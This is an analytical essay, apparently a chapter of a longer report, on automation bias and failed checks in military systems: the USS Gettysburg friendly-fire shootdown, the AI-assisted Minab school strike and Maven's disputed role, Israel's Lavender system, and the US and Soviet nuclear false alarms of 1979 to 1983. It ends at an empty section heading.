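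The two jets appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The mistake was plausible because the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to an American official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The crew of the first jet watched the Gettysburg's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

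Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." A cease-fire order could have prevented the second launch only if it had come within about a minute of the first. For the remaining four minutes, the safety of any other returning jets depended on the crew recognizing its mistake without help.

### How one fault weakened the next check

A ship has several ways to recognise a returning jet, and if one fails, another normally works. The simplest is to know when jets are due, so that the crew looks for them among the tracks. The Gettysburg's observers thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so they had no reason to identify an approaching object as one of their own.

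Link 16 should have corrected them, since aircraft use it to report their own positions. The network had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, so the evening's long outage alone cannot explain the mistake. But Link 16 had worked poorly on the Gettysburg for weeks and had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shootdown. Investigators quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* listed a fault in these position reports among the ship's deficiencies.

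With position reports unreliable, the crew needed the radar more. But the ship had to restrict the SPY-1's coverage while the helicopter was landing, and full coverage returned only shortly before the engagements. An aircraft whose track begins late and close to the ship is easier to mistake for a missile, because the crew has not watched it leave the carrier, circle and turn for home. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft, was overhead and might have filled the gap, but its radar was also having problems.

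That left the crew relying mainly on IFF to identify aircraft. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off during the cruise, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes not matching a reply to the right track. The new watch team did not know that it was malfunctioning that night.

This gap in their knowledge mattered because a missing IFF reply is weaker evidence of a missile when the ship's own equipment is losing replies. As an invented example, suppose that a missile never answers an IFF query, that a friendly jet fails to answer once in 100 times when the ship's equipment works, and that a crew initially puts the odds at ten to one in favour of a friendly jet. If no reply comes, the crew should put the chance of a missile at about 91 per cent. If a fault on the ship loses half of all friendly replies, the chance is only about 17 per cent, but a crew unaware of the fault will still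 put it at 91 per cent.

The last check was other crew members. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that colleagues did not step in firmly enough when something looked wrong. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

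### The captain's decision and the fault across the fleet

According to TWZ, the investigators concluded that the captain was wrong to shoot, given all the information available to him. Task & Purpose quotes them as calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent" and adding that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

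This standard is stricter than that of the 1988 investigators, who judged Rogers largely by what his team had told him and found that he had acted prudently. The correct altitude was available on the Vincennes too, on a console next to the captain, so his decision would have looked worse if they had judged it by all the information on board.

The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown, but this is hard to reconcile with the passages that TWZ quotes, in which the investigators include the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the reasons for their verdict. A Navy official also told reporters that the IFF fault, which concerned how the system worked with other equipment, was "across the board" and not confined to the Gettysburg or even to cruisers. More than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. This was a common-mode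 failure, like the software fault that led Airbus to recall its A320s in 2025, so another ship with the same software would not have given the group an independent check.

Another official said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The figure covers more than the IFF fault, and the officials said the repairs were still under way. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. The IFF fault was not hard to mitigate by the definition used for the Patriot's clock error, because correcting it does not make the ship worse at stopping missiles. The Navy was slow to act on the fault because reports of the failures did not travel properly up the chain of command.

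### Did the Navy guard against automation bias better than the Army?

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired. They argue that the Army's doctrine and drills biased Patriot crews towards trusting the machine, as the friendly fire of 2003 showed, while the Navy biased its crews towards human judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the software is in an automatic mode. They conclude that efforts against automation bias "can be successful", but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. They treat the Vincennes as an example of the opposite error, in which people disregarded a machine that was right.

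The Vincennes doesn't fit that description neatly. Its crew put great faith in one stray reply on the IFF display, which supported their fear of an attack, and disregarded the altitude readout, which contradicted it.

The Gettysburg case is stronger evidence against the Navy's protection. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where people follow a machine's wrong direction, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine did not alert them. The Gettysburg's crew made an error close to the second kind. Air Force Times quotes the investigators on the crew's "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Having several people in the room did not help much, because they had the same faulty information and did not challenge one another.

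In the Navy's favour, Kahn and colleagues cite a 1991 training manual that warns sailors that their IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and tells them to get other aircraft to look at the contact. But the passage continues: "If time is short", and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed the manual exactly could have made the same mistake as the Gettysburg's crew, who may never have seen a manual that old.

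Part of the comparison still holds. In 2003 the Patriot's software had classified a Tornado as a missile before the crew fired. On the Gettysburg the jets were "unknown", and according to public accounts the crew judged them to be cruise missiles. That looks more like the Vincennes, where people under attack saw the attack they expected, than like a crew deferring to a machine. The Navy's findings of too little joint training and weak backup also fit the broader argument by Kahn and colleagues that training and procedures shape how people use automation.

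There are too few cases to rank the two services, but the Gettysburg case shows that a preference for human judgement gives little protection when everyone involved depends on the same instruments. Better joint training and a warning at the change of watch would have helped that night without weakening the ship's defences. Requiring crews to hold fire on any unknown contact until they have independent confirmation would also protect returning jets, but the ship could be lost if the contact were a real cruise missile.

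## AI-assisted target selection: the Minab school strike of February 2026

The Maven Smart System is software from the American company Palantir that US commanders use to choose targets and plan strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American records still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years.

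The Patriot and Aegis crews had seconds or minutes to identify a moving aircraft, whereas US analysts could have checked the school at any time in those ten years. Maven did not create the false record, but it may have contributed to reviewers' failure to catch it. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October, so much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

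### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven to let software search drone video for people and vehicles. According to *Maven's dawn*, an analysis by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and Palantir took over. The project produced computer vision programs and the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, radar, satellite pictures and written reports on one screen.

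Planning a strike used to take hours or days, but staff can now do it in minutes by clicking, dragging and dropping in the Maven Smart System. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the system can also suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them by fuel and munitions. The language model Claude scans and summarises documents for the system's users. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a larger role for Claude, saying that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The article doesn't explain how, and it may attribute the whole system's output to the language model.

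The vision programs are most useful for targets that are unknown or moving. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, they detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the three men in it were farm workers on their way home, and two of them died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software correctly detected the vehicle but did not show the commander who was inside.

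For a fixed site such as the one in Minab, the software can start from a record that people made years earlier. No published account describes a vision program misreading the school or a language model inventing a fact about it.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, dates the end of this work to no later than 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

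One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database that US staff use to develop targets. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

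The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore still labelled the building as military when Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, prepared for war. Officers there reportedly used the label to produce strike coordinates without checking it against recent images.

The New York Times reported that the targeting imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the playground had appeared. The imagery's age therefore can't be the whole explanation, because someone who studied it closely should have seen signs of a school.

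Central Command had other chances to catch the error. Commanders can order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a proposed target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command skipped it. Albergotti also describes a review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The software is good at detecting changes, but it examines the site only after a person has noticed one.

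The failure came from outdated data, and most of it was not hard to mitigate. US forces could have linked the analyst's tool to the target database, or blocked any target without a recent image, without becoming much less able to hit real bases. The problem was also familiar. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map, and some US target data for Syria in the 2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Congress's auditors had criticised the target database in 2020.

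### The strike and the number of dead

American and Israeli air strikes began at 9.45 on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open. The provincial governor said missiles hit the school an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). After the first explosion, the head teacher reportedly moved the pupils into a prayer room and telephoned their parents. The next missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missile strikes on the compound, while a United Nations fact-finding mission counts two on the school.

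The UN mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor put it at 156, including 120 pupils, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Just Security reported at least 165 dead, and a separate UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not adopt that figure as a final count. The mission could not enter Iran. Its report, which covers the whole country, draws on 73 witnesses, satellite images, video and Iranian government documents, as its chair explained in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026).

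### Conflicting accounts of Maven's role

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. By 11 March, news organisations were reporting that a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces likely responsible.

A week later, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed intelligence work done by people. By their account, the base was a "deliberate" target, chosen long in advance and placed on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Analysts had either missed the changes in the satellite pictures and the public information about the school or failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti added that AI probably would not have made this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

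Bloomberg's account, published in September, relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command had trusted the system too much, expecting it to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence, although Torpey notes that it is unclear why they believed it could. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

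Both accounts trace the false label to people and an old database, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. They differ on what happened next, and Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence because they had taken part in the review. Their account also makes Palantir's defence irrelevant, because software can work exactly as its makers intended and still contribute to an accident if its users think it performs a check that it doesn't. The Gettysburg's crew made a similar mistake when they assumed that their IFF was working.

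The UN mission reported that American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This detail fits neither account easily. It might explain why the site ranked so highly on the first day, but not why planners believed the school building was military. The mission rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by acting recklessly, and called the failure to verify the target "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*.

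The Pentagon's full report could settle some of this. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been almost complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

### The time available to check 1,000 targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra confirmation. The time available per target depends on the number of reviewers, which is not public. The table is based on the assumptions that each reviewer works ten hours on the day before the attack and that one person checks each target.

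| Reviewers (hypothetical) | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds |
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 20 | 12 minutes |
| 70 | 42 minutes |

Suppose a careful check takes 40 minutes, because the reviewer has to find a recent satellite image, compare it with an older one, search maps and websites in Persian, and record the result. A team of 20 would have less than a third of the time it needed. If two people had to check each target independently, each would have only six minutes per target. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

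Maven makes this harder because it speeds up only part of the work. If software cuts the time to draw up a target list from ten hours to ten minutes, staff can propose many more targets in a day, but a person still takes as long as before to read a satellite picture. The military then has to hire more reviewers or give each target less attention.

The military can, however, check fixed sites before a war starts. Suppose that the list for a country contains 10,000 sites and that an analyst works 1,700 hours a year. Checking every site once a year at 40 minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, the work of four analysts. Even if each check took eight hours, 47 analysts could do it. The real list may be longer and the work harder, but the calculation suggests that the shortage of time just before the war was largely avoidable.

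Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, blames the neglect of targeting as a career. He told the Los Angeles Times that the career had declined while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. However, nobody can check targets in advance if they appear during the fighting.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

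Bloomberg's sources say that some staff trusted Maven too much. Experiments can test how readily people place too much trust in automated systems, although most participants have been civilians.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest such study. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was hard or when the researchers described its source as highly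 competent.

This pattern suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could be worse than none if it gives users confidence without teaching them where the tool fails. Staff who believed that Maven looked for stale records would have had this kind of confidence. But the participants were members of the public judging aircraft in a survey, with no training and no responsibility for the result, so the effect may differ considerably in size among professional targeteers.

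In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion that the researchers had generated at random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Because the advice was random, they had no good reason to follow it, even when doing so happened to give the right answer. However, the task was designed to leave people unsure, and an analyst with a clear, recent photograph of a playground should be harder to sway.

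In both studies, people formed their own view before they got the advice. Users of Maven may see the recommendation first, which is probably worse. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, where participants judged defendants in imaginary criminal cases. Wrong advice misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. A command could apply this by having one analyst classify a building from recent images without knowing how the database or the software had classified it. This would take more analyst time per target.

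In these experiments, people abandoned their own opinions because a machine disagreed. None of the experiments reproduces what reportedly happened before the Minab strike, when staff at Central Command may never have formed an opinion about the building because they thought the software had already checked it.

### The disputed reports on Lavender

The best-known earlier controversy about targeting software concerns Israel's Lavender system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning program that rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the first weeks of the war. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target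 was a man.

The officers said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then approved sweeping use of the list. If the figures are right and the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link to an armed group. A 20-second check of each name could catch an obvious error, such as a woman on a list of men, but could not show whether a man was a militant.

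The Israel Defense Forces denied the central claim, saying they did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. They said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Part of this dispute is about whether to call a program that cross-references intelligence and scores each person a database or a target selector. The more important disagreement is about how thoroughly people checked its output, and outsiders can't resolve it. Abraham's sources had first-hand experience, but they were few and anonymous, and they may have served in units with unusually loose practices. The army's statement describes its rules, which officers may not have followed. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would show which description is closer to the truth, but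 Israel has not released them.

Lavender and Maven also fail in different ways. On Abraham's account, Lavender made uncertain inferences about people from patterns in their data, so some errors were inevitable and the army knew roughly how many to expect. The Minab record was out of date, and one good photograph would have been enough to correct it. In both cases, software produced targets faster than people could examine them properly.

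### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi tried to answer this question by studying Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's vision programs in December 2017 after training them on thousands of hours of local drone footage. Shabibi concluded that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the software reduced it.

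The finding counts against confident claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that involved Maven is still classified. As a hypothetical example, suppose that US forces carried out 100 strikes after the software arrived, that 15 of them harmed civilians, and that Maven assisted in 20. These totals would be the same whether Maven assisted in all 15 harmful strikes, giving it a civilian harm rate of 75 per cent, or in none of them.

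At about the same time, in March 2017, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the air campaign intensified. Either change could have raised civilian deaths even if the software had no effect. An analyst could allow for this by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same districts, but only the Pentagon has the necessary records.

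### Central Command's new AI checks

Central Command responded to the Minab strike by using more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian, though people still make the final decision. The command also added more publicly available information and stricter rules for updating planned targets before a strike.

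The argument for the checks is strong in a case like Minab, where the evidence of a school was public. Software can search maps, websites and business listings for 1,000 sites far faster than a team of analysts can. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new features had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were.

Language models can misread evidence or invent it. According to *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (IBTimes UK, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target 69 to 72 per cent of the time in simulated trials by the testing company Vals AI. The trials don't measure the error rate of Central Command's software, which may use other models and data, but they weaken the assumption, common in March, that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. Torpey recounts a separate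 case in which a chatbot used by a special operations analyst falsely reported nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship.

The net benefit of a check depends on how many errors it catches and how people behave once they have it. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, and that reviewers working unaided would catch five. Suppose also that an automated check would catch eight of the ten and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the genuine military sites. It would flag about 58 targets in total, which four analysts could examine in a day, spending 40 minutes on each. Even if reviewers stopped looking at the unflagged targets, two civilian sites would get through instead of five.

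If the check is weaker and catches only three of the ten, the result depends on how reviewers use it. If they trust it and look only at what it flags, seven civilian sites get through, more than with no software. If they still review every target as carefully as before, and their errors are unrelated to the software's, three or four get through. Staff who believed that Maven flagged stale records before it did may find it hard to keep reviewing every target carefully now that it does.

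The software and the reviewer may also make the same mistake if both rely on the same old photograph, which is a common-mode failure. Iran could also exploit the check. If an entry on an online map is enough to stop a strike, it could add a fake school next to every missile store. Central Command could give such entries less weight, but then the software would be more likely to miss a real school.

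Maven also cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst uses the new check and removes a school from one day's list, the old label stays in the database until someone changes it by hand, so the site can return as a candidate on the next list.

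## Nuclear warning systems: the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Analysts had years to notice that the school at Minab was on a target list by mistake, but officers who watch for a nuclear attack have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In November 1979 and June 1980, American command posts received false reports of Soviet missiles, and in September 1983 a Soviet post received a false report of American ones. People recognised all three alarms as false before anyone launched a weapon.

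The computers involved followed written rules. The US government has declassified many memos about the American alarms. Almost no documents are available about the Soviet one, so historians have to rely on memoirs and interviews (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

### From a missile launch to the president

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, collected warning data inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated the 1980 alarms, explains how a warning travelled. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. The two types of sensor are independent because they measure different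 things. Sunlight on a cloud might register on a satellite's sensor as a rocket motor, but it produces no radar echo.

The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a backup post in Maryland. All other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. If the data looked ambiguous, duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. The next level, a "threat assessment conference", brought in senior officers and triggered precautions such as getting command aircraft into the air. Only the third level, a "missile attack conference", included the president.

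The table uses figures from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) and from Hart and Goldwater. The last row is an estimate by Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Flight of an intercontinental missile | About 30 minutes |
| Time left after satellites detect it | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Time left after the northern radars detect it | About 15 minutes |
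| Time left after radar detects a missile from a submarine near the coast | 3 to 7 minutes |
| President's time to decide on retaliation | 3 to 7 minutes |

If officers waited for the northern radars and then took six minutes to assess the data, about nine minutes would remain. If the president took seven minutes to decide, the missile crews would have two minutes to receive the order and launch. A submarine missile might land before the president had decided. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, got a call about a submarine missile, but the radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom later wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

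A president can also wait for the first explosions and retaliate with the weapons that survive. The short deadlines matter most if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them, an option US planners adopted in the late 1970s.

### The official count

Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences over 18 months.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
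| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences about a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Officers therefore considered a possible threat to North America 147 times, or about once every four days, and none was an attack. The 3,703 routine conferences are a poor measure of false alarms because many concerned harmless heat sources or planned changes to the sensors. One of the four threat assessment conferences was also about real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had launched in training in March 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, probably by mistake, because the Pentagon and the senators record only a display conference that day.

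The routine figures also leave out false messages created inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD thought there were two or three of these a year, but nobody kept a record of them before June 1980.

### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow reached the live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive.

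Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the sequence to Carter in a memo included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and found none, and the satellites showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment.

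In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's account is more credible because he wrote it in a top secret memo within two weeks of the event, although he had an interest in defending the system.

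Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but investigators spent four months trying to reproduce the failure and could not. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both. The failure was possible because NORAD tested software on the machines it used for live warning, after the government refused it money for a separate test computer. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test site for $16 million.

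Before the site opened, test data entered the live system twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980 the computer at a new radar station processed a simulated missile as a real one. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Brown had assured Carter the previous November that new rules on advance warning had made a repeat impossible. Test data still got in, but the rules made the second error easy to catch, because NORAD had told every command post about the test 72 hours earlier.

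### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see the false numbers they were sending.

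The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody reacted. The timeline for 3 June combines the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) with the reconstruction in Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
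| 2 | The command orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
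| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 to 33 | The conference and the bomber alert end |

The president's airborne command post also taxied to its take-off position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon.

Officers told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that they had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. The last clue was partly luck, because the chip corrupted each line differently. If it had reported the same 200 missiles to every post, the reports would have agreed, as the two Patriot batteries' reports did in 2003.

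The alarm then lasted half an hour, which is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, and the timeline supports him. The conference triggered the launch of the Pacific aircraft 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Podvig thinks the officers followed their checklists too closely, and that the checklists had no step for a display nobody trusted.

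This was probably also the night when Brzezinski came within a minute of waking Carter. According to Robert Gates's memoirs, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. In a third call, he said that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive used that date in 2012. Kimball (2019) dates the calls to 3 June 1980. June fits better, since that alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. Washington time. The 200 submarine missiles and 2,020 intercontinental missiles also add up to about the 2,200 that Odom reported.

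NORAD then added a program to catch the error and ran the computers in the same configuration to find its source. On 6 June the false missile warnings returned despite the new program, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Officers recognised the error within about four minutes, but the Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

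The lasting repairs were simple. NORAD changed the format of the line check, added error checks, and installed a screen that showed its officers what they were sending. According to the talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, the Strategic Air Command would now alert its crews only if it had a positive assessment from NORAD or data directly from the sensors. These changes did not make the system worse at detecting a real attack, so, by the definition used for the Patriot's clock error, the failure was not hard to mitigate.

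The diagnosis of a faulty 46-cent chip was not certain. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Podvig points out that stray twos do not explain why one screen showed 9,000 missiles while another showed six. In 1985, GAO testified to Congress that false events had not stopped (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

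### Petrov and the satellites

In both American cases the sensors worked correctly, and the fault was in the computers or communications behind them. The Soviet false alarm on the night of 26 September 1983 came from a sensor error. The Soviet Union had recently put early-warning satellites into service, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellites' command centre when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle.

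Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch and found none. He had also learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He reported a false alarm. In later interviews he said that he had decided within about five minutes without being sure, and that more than 20 minutes passed before he knew he was right. Ground radar was the independent check, but the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to detect the missiles early.

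Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and this reasoning would have worked badly in the American cases. The screens in 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, as they would in a real attack. If the clouds in 1983 had produced 500 false launches instead of five, Petrov would have lost his best reason for doubt.

Podvig (2025) gives good reasons to think the danger was smaller than popular accounts suggest when they say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so an alarm alone would not normally have led to a launch. If Petrov had reported an attack, the warning would have gone to the General Staff and then to the political leaders. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to send a launch order, and would then have waited for nuclear explosions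 on Soviet territory. Petrov's report stopped the process at its first stage. However, Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn, and nobody can know how they would have reacted to a confirmed warning.

### Weapons that must always work and never go off by mistake

Warning checks are meant to stop leaders from ordering a launch by mistake, while other safeguards are meant to prevent a launch that no leader has ordered. Under two-person control, no one can launch or arm a nuclear weapon alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. Many weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code.

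Nuclear planners call the underlying problem "always/never" because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Each safeguard against unauthorised use adds a way for a valid order to fail. For example, suppose a missile officer would fail to carry out a valid order once in 100 times and would attempt an unauthorised launch once in 10,000. If a launch requires two officers, acting independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in 100 million, but a valid order now fails about once in 50 times. The protection against an unauthorised launch is much weaker if one officer can persuade the other.

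Military organisations may resist locks on nuclear weapons because locks could delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that until 1977 the Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the codes could not cause a delay. The Air Force has denied this. Soviet designers put more weight on preventing unauthorised launches. In peacetime, their system could not carry out a launch order until leaders had issued a preliminary command, and one design rule required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

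None of these locks would stop a launch ordered by a president who believed a false alarm, because the order would be valid, the codes would be correct, and two officers would turn their keys as trained.

### Sagan's case against redundancy

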